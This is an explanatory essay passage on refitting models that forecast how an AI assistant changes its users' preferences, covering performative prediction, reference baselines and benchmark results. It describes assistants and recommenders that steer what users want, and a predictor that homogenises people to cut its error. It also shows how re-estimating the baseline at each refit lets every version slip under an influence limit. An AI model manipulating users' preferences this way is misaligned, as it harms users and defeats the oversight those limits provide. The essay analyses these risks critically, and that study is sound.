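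The questions for a dynamics model come from the policy that developers want to check, so this measure concentrates on the situations that matter for the decision. But it can fail badly for a new policy. Suppose a company wants to check a policy of plain replies, but 95 of its 100 recent records involve warm replies and only 5 involve plain ones. The model was once accurate on both kinds but is now wrong on every plain one. If the similarity is 1 between records of the same kind and 0 otherwise, the staleness cost per question is only 5/100, or 0.05. With no plain replies in the log, it would be 0, and the company would keep the model because it had no evidence against it. Dividing by the total similarity instead of the number of records would give 1 in the first case and be undefined in the second, which would at least alert the developers.

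Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested three rules, each tuned on past data to keep the total cost low. The first refits when the current staleness cost passes a threshold, the second when the cost since the last refit adds up to a threshold, and the third at fixed intervals. The table shows how far each rule's total cost exceeded the best possible on three real datasets, along with ADWIN's:

| | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest types |
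| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| Cumulative threshold | 40% | 5% | 28% |
| Fixed interval | 64% | 5% | 38% |
| ADWIN | 286% | 86% | 74% |

Refitting at a fixed interval did well only where the data had a regular pattern over time. ADWIN had high costs, but its models answered at least as many questions correctly as those from the other rules on all three datasets. On the forest data, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 66% for the threshold rule, but ADWIN refit 43 times and the threshold rule only 17. A company that cares much more about accuracy than about the cost of refitting might prefer ADWIN.

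Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found that fixed schedules usually did better than alarms when the number of refits was strictly limited. His simulated data changed halfway through, either suddenly, gradually or back and forth between two states. This table shows the average accuracy after the change for models that learned nothing between refits:

| | Sudden | Gradual | Back and forth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
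| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Refit when errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Refit when ADWIN raises an alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never refit | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold often used up its refits on random noise before the change came, and ADWIN tended to miss gradual change. However, the test was biased towards the schedule, because evenly spaced refits always left about half the budget for after the halfway point. Dasari's threshold also ignored the cost of refitting, while Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tuned theirs to that cost. Another remedy is the threshold rule in *RCCDA* (2025), which provably stays within a resource budget.

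When Dasari's models also made a small adjustment after every observation, the rule for when to refit hardly mattered, and never doing a full refit worked as well as any schedule. Skipping full refits would be attractive for an assistant, but he used a simple linear classifier that received the correct answer immediately after each prediction. A dynamics model gets such immediate feedback on a user's next choice, but not on how the user will have changed by next season.

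If drift comes in jumps, the best plan depends on how long conditions last between them. Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift*, proved that a company with a limited budget should do all its training straight after each jump if the expected time until the next jump shrinks the longer conditions last. Monthly launches fit this description, since three weeks after one launch the next is a week away. If the expected time grows instead, this plan is no longer the best. The proof assumes that data about the new conditions arrive at once, which isn't true of slow changes in preferences.

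Dasari calls fixed schedules the industry's standard practice and gives nightly retraining as an example. None of these studies gives a refitting interval for a model of how an assistant changes its users' preferences, so a company would have to work out its own.

### When users react to every refit

Refitting can itself lead to more drift, which the discussion so far has treated as independent of what the company does. The company uses each new dynamics model to train a new policy, and users may then change again. Suppose users' average liking for warm replies is 40 out of 100 before launch. The more the company expects users to like warmth, the warmer it makes the assistant, and users grow to like what they get. Suppose the average therefore becomes 40 plus half of the prediction in use.

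The first model predicts 40. Using it raises the average to 40 + 40/2 = 60. The company refits and predicts 60, which raises the average to 70. The next refit predicts 70, and the average becomes 75. With further refits, the predictions approach 80, which is the stable point because 40 + 80/2 = 80. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) contains an example of the same form. If the average is a base level *b* plus ε times the prediction, with ε below 1, the stable point is *b*/(1 − ε).

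Each refit here halves the remaining gap, so the model is off by 20 points after the launch, then by 10, 5 and 2.5. Because each refit is worth half as much as the one before, a fixed schedule would refit too rarely at first and too often later. Refitting also doesn't keep people's liking for warmth near 40, and whether 80 is a good level for it to reach is a separate question.

If ε were 0.9, each refit would remove only a tenth of the remaining gap, and about 35% of the original gap would remain after ten refits. If ε were 1 or more, refitting would never close the gap.

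### What if users are drifting anyway?

Lee and Zrnic proved in June 2026 how well refitting works when some drift is induced and some comes from outside. As before, αₜ is the share of the data that doesn't depend on the model. If the company refits every period on the latest data, then

distance to the stable point after the refit ≤ γₜ × distance before it

with

γₜ = (1 − αₜ) × εβ/μ

Here ε limits how far the data move when the deployed model changes by one unit, β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, and μ is the smallest upward curvature of the loss around its best model. In the 40-to-80 example with squared error, β and μ are equal and there is no outside drift, so γ equals ε, which is one half.

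Outside data make refitting more stable, because the people who supply them don't react to the model. Suppose half of the data come from people whose liking for warmth is 40 whatever the company does, and the other half from people whose liking is 40 plus half the prediction. The average is then 40 plus a quarter of the prediction. Successive predictions are 40, 50, 52.5 and so on, approaching a stable point of about 53, and each refit removes three-quarters of the remaining gap.

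But the outside group can also move the stable point. If its average rises by 1 point a month, the stable point rises by two-thirds of a point a month. A company that refits monthly will never catch up, though in this example it settles only about 0.9 points behind. Lee and Zrnic's theorem covers this case too. Adding up, over all periods, how much worse the deployed models did than the stable ones, the total is at most

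*B*/(1 − γ) × (starting distance + total distance the stable point has moved)

where γ is the largest possible value of γₜ and *B* limits how fast a model's loss can change as the model changes. If outside drift jumps about unpredictably, the second distance grows quickly and refitting on the latest data helps little.

The theorem assumes that γ is below 1, that the loss has a single well-defined minimum, that the data change without jumps as the model changes, and that people have fully reacted to one model before the company fits the next. The neural networks that developers would use as dynamics models generally don't meet the condition on the loss, so the theorem suggests what to expect from them but doesn't guarantee it.

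The assumption about jumps matters most if the company uses a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* gives an example in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. A school might produce something like this by giving extra help only to students it expects to fail. In the paper's example, the prediction of a model refit on the latest data alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and refitting more often only makes it switch more often.

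Keeping the old data helps here. If the company predicts the average of all outcomes so far, starting from 0, its predictions are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, and they settle towards one half. The paper proves more generally that if a company updates its models with a suitable method, such as refitting on the full history under certain losses, and then picks at random among all the versions, the mixture becomes stable however people respond. This conflicts with the earlier advice on windows, because old data make forecasts worse when users drift for outside reasons but can prevent large swings when users are reacting to the model.

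### Deploying at once or waiting for more data

A company can update the model after each observation and deploy it immediately, or it can make many updates on data gathered under one version before releasing the next. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call these *greedy* and *lazy* deployment. Under greedy deployment, each new observation comes from people reacting to a slightly different model.

Greedy and lazy deployment both eventually reach the stable point under conditions like those in Lee and Zrnic's theorem. In simulations, greedy deployment did better when people reacted weakly, because the data hardly changed between updates. When people reacted strongly, it did worse than lazy deployment, which can find the best model for current conditions before the next deployment changes them.

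Lazy deployment also needs far fewer releases. Ignoring constants, greedy deployment needs about 100 observations and 100 releases to reduce the squared distance to the stable point to 0.01. If the number of observations between releases grows with the square of the number of releases so far, lazy deployment needs around 1,000 observations but only 10 releases. Assistants produce plenty of observations, while every release requires new safety tests and makes users get used to another version.

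Lee and Zrnic extended both results to outside drift. Their guarantee for greedy deployment holds only if the stable point's movement shrinks fast enough over time. Their guarantee for lazy deployment is less demanding, though they don't know whether greedy deployment is actually worse or just harder to analyse.

### Why a ten-week forecast takes ten weeks to check

A model's prediction of how ten weeks with an assistant will change someone takes ten weeks to check. If the company updates the assistant every four weeks, a person who joins on launch day spends four weeks with the first version, four with the second and two with the third. Nobody uses any version for ten weeks, so no user's history can test the prediction for a single version. The company could keep a holdout group on the first version for the whole period, but by the time the results came in, everyone else would be on the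 third.

The company can get some evidence earlier by checking each prediction of a user's next choice within days. But small errors in single steps can add up over ten weeks, and an effect such as growing reliance may barely show in the first four weeks.

The simple rule can include this delay. If the newest usable data are always *h* weeks old, even a freshly refit model is already *h* weeks out of date, and the weekly cost becomes

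*c*/*n* + *kn*/2 + *kh*

The last term doesn't contain *n*, so the best interval stays the same and no schedule can remove the extra cost. With a *c* of 50, a *k* of 1 and a delay of 10 weeks, refitting every 10 weeks costs 20 a week, compared with 10 without the delay. Refitting every 5 weeks would cost 22.5.

Refitting also takes time. Dasari found that if training and deploying a model takes slightly longer than the interval between refits, every second refit gets skipped. In his simulation, a delay of 520 steps and an interval of 500 cut 20 planned refits to about 10. For a dynamics model, the delay also includes training and testing a new policy, because users don't benefit from a better forecast until the assistant changes.

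Users may also react slowly. In the 40-to-80 example, suppose people move half of the remaining distance each month. After the company deploys the first model, the average goes from 40 to 50, then 55, then 57.5, towards 60. After one month, the company would see only half of the launch's eventual effect. If it refits every month, the predictions go 40, 50, 57.5, 63 and still approach 80, but more slowly. Brown and colleagues worked out when repeated refitting still converges in this kind of setting.

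Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in some cases, such as lending, people might take years to adapt fully. They write that they "know of no solution to this problem" when developers can learn about the response only by deploying models and watching. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) describes an algorithm that simulates people's gradual response, so that developers don't have to wait for it after each deployment. In a case as simple as this one, the company could do something similar by hand. Rises of 10 and then 5 points suggest that each later rise will be half the one before, for a total of 20. But two months of data can't show that the pattern will hold, and they would miss an effect that began in the third month.

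### Why habituation needs more than frequent refits

Suppose an assistant launches in January, when all its users are new. Each user's liking for warm replies rises by 2 points a week in their first month, 1 in their second and 0.5 after that. A model that doesn't account for users' tenure is refit at the end of each month on that month's data. It predicts a rise of 2 points a week for February, when the true figure is 1, and 1 for March, when the true figure is 0.5. Its prediction of 0.5 for April is correct. If many new users then join, the model predicts 0.5 for them too, although their liking will rise by 2 points a week in their first month.

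Refitting every week would shorten the lag in February and March, but the model would still give newcomers and experienced users the same forecast. The law never changed in this example, so a model that included tenure, fitted once at the end of March, would have been right about both groups in April. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking versions' lead in engagingness fell from 11 points to 4 over twenty sessions. A model without tenure, refit on the last session, would predict a 4-point lead for people just starting.

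How long people have used the system is a simple measure of how far they have adapted, but it can mislead if the users who responded most have left, as in the earlier example of fast movers who quit within two months.

After an update, someone who signed up a year ago may have used the current version for only a week. If a new version feels fresh and partly undoes the habituation, the model needs the time since the last update as an input, as well as the time since sign-up. With an update every four weeks, nobody uses the same version for longer than that, so the data can't show how people would respond in a fifth week.

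## Is refitting enough?

In the example of the assistant that keeps getting warmer, users' average liking for warm replies is 40 out of 100 before launch and approaches 80 after repeated refits. The model is then accurate again, since it also predicts about 80, but the assistant has raised users' average liking by about 40 points.

Suppose the company had decided that the assistant must not move people by more than 20 points. The first version takes the average from 40 to 60, which is just within the limit. The next takes it to 70, which is 30 points above where people started. But if the company re-estimates the starting point at every refit, it will record a rise of only 10 points for this version and 5 for the one after. Every version then stays within the limit, even though together they double people's liking for warmth.

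### A better predictor can move people further

A stable point is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, but a different model might have produced data that are easier to fit. A *performatively optimal* model is the one with the smallest error once its effect on the data is taken into account. Lee and Zrnic write the quantity it minimises as

PR(*m*) = E[ loss(*z*, *m*) ], with *z* drawn from *D*(*m*)

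where *D*(*m*) is again the data that result from deploying model *m*. The model appears twice, because changing it changes both the predictions and the people.

In the 40-to-80 example, using a prediction of *m* leads to an average of 40 + *m*/2, so the prediction misses the average by 40 − *m*/2. Now suppose that a warmer assistant also makes users more alike, so that the variance of their liking for warmth is 300 − 2*m*. The mean squared error is then

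(40 − *m*/2)² + 300 − 2*m*

The total error is 140 at the stable point of 80, and its minimum is 136, at a prediction of 84. Predicting 84 raises the average to 82, so the model overestimates the average by 2 points, but its total error is smaller because people have become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues described the same incentive in recommenders that developers score on how well they predict clicks.

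The definition allows any loss, so the company could add a penalty for changing people's preferences. But the company would then have to know what those preferences would have been without the assistant, which is what the reference trajectory is meant to capture.

### Why new data can't supply the reference

Before launch, the company's records describe people who have never used the new assistant. A year later, almost everyone in the records has. The later records can show how an experienced user reacts to a plain reply today, but not how that person's preferences would have developed if the assistant had been plain all along. They also omit people who left because of how the assistant affected them. Newcomers still arrive without having used it, but they may differ from the people who joined first, and they may have spent the year using a rival's assistant.

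Carroll and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in their work on recommenders. Past policies may already have pushed the logged users towards extremes, so a forecast that starts from their present preferences will miss some of the harm. The researchers try to "turn back time" by simulating a different history from the beginning, but this doesn't recover every part of a person's original state of mind, such as what they expected the recommender to show them.

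Refitting on recent data can make this procedure worse. If the company keeps only the last ten weeks of records, the earliest record for someone who joined a year ago comes from about week 42. The "initial" preferences the network learns to infer would then be the ones that user had after about 42 weeks of warm replies.

### Three policies for the reference

The company could refit everything, including the reference. It could instead refit its predictions but freeze the reference at its value before launch, or renew the reference from a holdout group that still uses a plain assistant.

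In the invented cases below, average liking for warmth was 40 at launch. "Refit everything" means the company takes users' current preferences as the new starting point.

| What happened during the year | Users now | Without the assistant | True influence | Refit everything | Frozen reference | Holdout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the assistant changed people | 70 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
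| Only outside events changed people | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Both did | 70 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Both did, and friends influenced the holdout | 70 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

Refitting everything gives the right answer only when the assistant has not influenced the user's preferences. Still, it takes little effort, and there is a principled case for it because it judges each reply by what the person wants now. Someone who has come to love opera may not want a company to keep consulting their old tastes. But an assistant can also score well by this standard if it changes what people want and then satisfies them, as the recommender in the earlier example did by converting Bob to conspiracy theories.

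Freezing the reference prevents this gradual slide, and a theoretical result suggests why that can help. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a generative model that developers retrain on its own outputs after users have selected among them, while the users' preferences also change. If the developers train only on those outputs, any output with a big enough head start can take over permanently. If they also mix in some data from a fixed reference distribution every round, the system always ends up in the same state, wherever it began. But the theorem doesn't show that this state is a good one, and its reference is training data, not a standard for judging how people have changed.

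The main objection to a frozen reference is that it treats legitimate change as damage. Survey data published with *HorizonBench* suggest that such change is common. Over 13 weeks, 160 people repeatedly described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they rated the same six again. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way, about 82 (17.5%) came with a shift of at least three points on a seven-point scale in two to five of the six preferences. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that the events caused the shifts, and people may have picked events they expected to matter. Still, a company with a frozen reference could blame its assistant for many such changes.

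A frozen reference can also reward a system for undoing a change. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, preferences are directions on a circle. Suppose a user started at 130° and has since moved to 80° for reasons of their own. If we ignore the natural-preference term, a recommender that serves an item at 80° earns 1.64: 1 for pleasing the user now and 0.64 for how much the user would have liked the item at the start. If it first steers the user back to 130°, it can earn 2. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody wants a system that actively works to keep people's preferences the same.

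The company can reduce the problem by keeping its old estimate of how people's preferences develop with a plain assistant, but feeding in what has happened to each person since, such as a promotion or a bereavement. The reference would then follow the kinds of change that appear in the old records. It would still miss a change in how preferences develop, for instance if the whole public grew tired of warm AI.

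A holdout can pick up that kind of change, so in the best case it is the most accurate of the three. In practice it is limited by its cost, by users leaving it, and by contact between its users and others. Even a perfect holdout would measure an assistant's influence without separating good influence from bad. If an assistant helps someone come to enjoy exercise, comparison with the holdout will count that as influence to be penalised.

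In their 2024 paper on AI systems that can change what people want, Carroll and colleagues make this objection to any standard based on how preferences would have evolved naturally. They add that scoring a system by people's natural preferences can still give it an incentive to influence them. They therefore consider a stricter rule, which lets a system satisfy people's current preferences only through policies that leave those preferences to develop as they would have anyway. This rules out influence but may permit little beyond what a do-nothing baseline would do.

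In the third row of the table, a holdout would show that the assistant caused 20 of the 30 points. Finding out whether users welcome those 20 points requires asking them, because refitting the model can't show it.

### Does refitting recover what users want?

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the most hopeful answer. He assumes that part of what people do doesn't depend on the deployed model. For example, the time people spend watching a video may depend partly on its quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it, which in turn depends on the platform's prediction. If *f*\* is quality and *h* is the prediction in use, the average watch time is α*f*\* + β*h*. Suppose the platform refits repeatedly, with a penalty δ on large predictions. As long as β is positive and less than 1 + δ, its predictions approach

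α*f*\* / (1 + δ − β)

This is a multiple of quality, so the platform ends up ranking the videos correctly, even if its predictions affect viewing far more than quality does. However, the predicted number of minutes can be badly wrong.

Hardt also shows how to separate the two parts after two refits. In the 40-to-80 example, successive predictions are 40, 60 and 70. They rise by 20 and then by 10, so β is ½, and the part that doesn't depend on the assistant is 60 − 40/2 = 40. This is people's original liking for warmth, which the company has recovered from data collected after the launch, without a holdout.

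This works only if nothing else is changing. Suppose liking for warmth would have risen anyway, from 40 to 44 and then to 48. The predictions would be 40, 64 and 80. The rises are 24 and 16, so the company would estimate β as ⅔ and the independent part as 64 − ⅔ × 40, or about 37, when the true figure by then is 48. Hardt notes that when conditions vary over time, the strength of the feedback can't be worked out from successive refits without further assumptions, and there may be no single stable point.

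The ranking can also be wrong if predictions affect some items more than others. Suppose plain replies would score 6 and warm ones 5 without any feedback, and β is 0.2 for plain replies and 0.5 for warm ones. With no penalty, refitting leads to predictions of 6/0.8 = 7.5 and 5/0.5 = 10, so warm replies rank higher. A penalty δ above 1 restores the right order but makes both predictions much too low. With a δ of 3, for instance, they are about 1.6 and 1.4.

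A larger gap between this theory and preference change is that, in Hardt's basic model, the system affects people only through the prediction now in use. If the platform stopped promoting a video, viewing would fall at once to the level that its quality supports. A lasting change in taste would become part of what looks like the independent signal, and refitting would recover the altered taste. A tendency can also be independent of the model without being good. For example, if people click on alarming headlines regardless of who recommends them, those clicks are also a stable signal.

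Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, in *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, reach a gloomier conclusion about a simplified AI system whose interests match those of its users. In their model, users adapt to the system, their prompts only partly reveal what they want, and developers always refit for the best immediate result without trying alternatives. In every version of the model, the system has some chance of settling on an outcome that isn't the best available. In some versions, it ends up worse than it started.

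The first kind of failure might arise when people ask an assistant to "look at my essay", some wanting corrections and others comments. If the assistant nearly always sends corrections, those who wanted comments will stop asking or make do with corrections. The data at the next refit will then seem to show that the request means corrections, so the refit will confirm the mistake even though the company wants to please its users.

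The two papers are compatible. Hardt's theorem lets deployment change how often each kind of item appears, but requires that every kind keep appearing. Banihashem and colleagues trace the failure to limited exploration, which can leave better options untried. Hardt's theorem doesn't cover an assistant that never sends comments on essays, however often the company refits it.

More frequent refits may do harm. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models how institutions, such as lenders, and their applicants keep adapting. In this model, faster retraining can lead to a state in which unqualified applicants succeed by gaming the system. The parallel is loose, because most users of an assistant have no motive to game it, but the result is still a reason to check what a shorter refitting interval does before adopting it.

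### Models that need fewer refits

The need to refit depends partly on how developers build the model. If the model has separate estimates for each group of users, a change in the mix of users doesn't require a refit, because the company can recount the users in each group and reweight the old estimates. But splitting users into groups leaves less data for each one, so each estimate has to rely on older behaviour.

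Including tenure also reduces the need to refit, and including exposure, meaning how much a person has used the system, may reduce it further. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, the lead of the relationship-seeking models shrank over twenty sessions in four weeks. For someone with four sessions in four weeks, a preference model based on weeks would forecast the full decline, while one based on sessions would forecast about a fifth of it. We can't tell from the trial which forecast is right, because its participants all had much the same schedule. Outside a trial, people also choose how much they use the assistant. If those who respond most use it most, what looks like an effect of use could be a difference between people.

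Another option is to widen the model's margin of error as the model ages. Suppose the company forecasts that a policy will raise liking for warmth by 17 points, with a margin of 1 point when the model is new and another 0.25 for each week since the last refit. If the company requires the top of the range to stay within a limit of 20 points, the policy passes through week 8, when the margin reaches 3 points. After that, the company must refit the model or choose a milder policy. During training, the same margin discourages a policy from exploiting forecasts that have become unreliable.

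The margin can grow only from past experience, so it suits gradual drift better than sudden change. If a price cut brought in the earlier example's late adopters in week 3, when the margin was still under 2, they would move 30 points over their first ten weeks.

Robust methods build this caution into the fitting. In *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026) choose the model that performs best on the worst-case data within a set distance of the observed data. A larger distance makes the model more cautious, and their method lets the distance depend on which model is in use. They prove that repeated refitting then approaches a stable point under conditions similar to those of Lee and Zrnic, and they bound how far that point can be from the performative optimum. They tested the method in a simulation of credit scoring.

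For a dynamics model, this would reduce the damage from modest drift between refits. But the worst case is still defined in terms of prediction, and the method searches for it near the latest data. Once the assistant has shifted the preferences of most users, the search is centred on those users.

### Learning by varying the system

A company could also learn how users respond by varying the assistant on purpose. In one method that Lee and Zrnic analyse, the developer makes two slightly different versions of a model, deploys each to half of the population, and compares their errors. The developer then shifts the model towards the version that did better and repeats the process.

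In the example where warmth makes people more alike, refitting stops at a prediction of 80. If the company instead tries 79 and 81, it finds mean squared errors of 142.25 and 138.25, so it keeps raising its prediction until it reaches 84. The experiment finds the performative optimum, as it should, and moves people further from where they began.

The same design is more useful if the company records how far each group's preferences move, as in the randomised experiments described earlier. It would then have direct evidence of how preferences change under different policies, including policies that no past version had used.

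This is an experiment on people, and it may change them in lasting ways. Carroll and colleagues trained their recommenders on a learned model partly because collecting data with unsafe policies is costly and risky. The company could use only volunteers, but they may respond differently from everyone else. If an effect takes ten weeks to appear, the company can make only about five comparisons a year. Lee and Zrnic's guarantee gets weaker as the number of adjustable quantities grows, so the method could work for adjusting a few settings, such as warmth and length, but not the millions of parameters in a neural network.

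### Can assistants notice the changes themselves?

If an assistant could work out from conversation how each person had changed, it would depend less on a forecast. *HorizonBench* tests this ability. Each question offers five replies, and where a preference has changed, one usually suits the old preference. The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly. Random guessing would score 20%. Ten models scored below that, which can happen because the benchmark keeps only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the history.

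The November 2026 version adds two newer models, tested on 200 questions about changed preferences:

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

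Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the length of the history wasn't the main obstacle. The models had trouble inferring a new preference from an event, such as a promotion, when the user never stated the preference. People can often make this inference. Given the old preference and the user's messages about the event, at least two of three annotators picked the intended new preference in 86.7% of 60 cases, although this was easier than answering the full question.

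Changed preferences account for only part of the difficulty. Across the 25 models, accuracy was just 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Of the wrong answers, 29.2% matched the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if mistakes were spread evenly. The large gain from a single sentence suggests a simple remedy, in which the assistant occasionally asks people whether their preferences have changed.

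In *HorizonBench*, life events, not the assistant, cause every change in user preferences. An assistant with a perfect score would know that a user now prefers direct advice, but it could get the same score whether a new job or its own replies had caused that preference.
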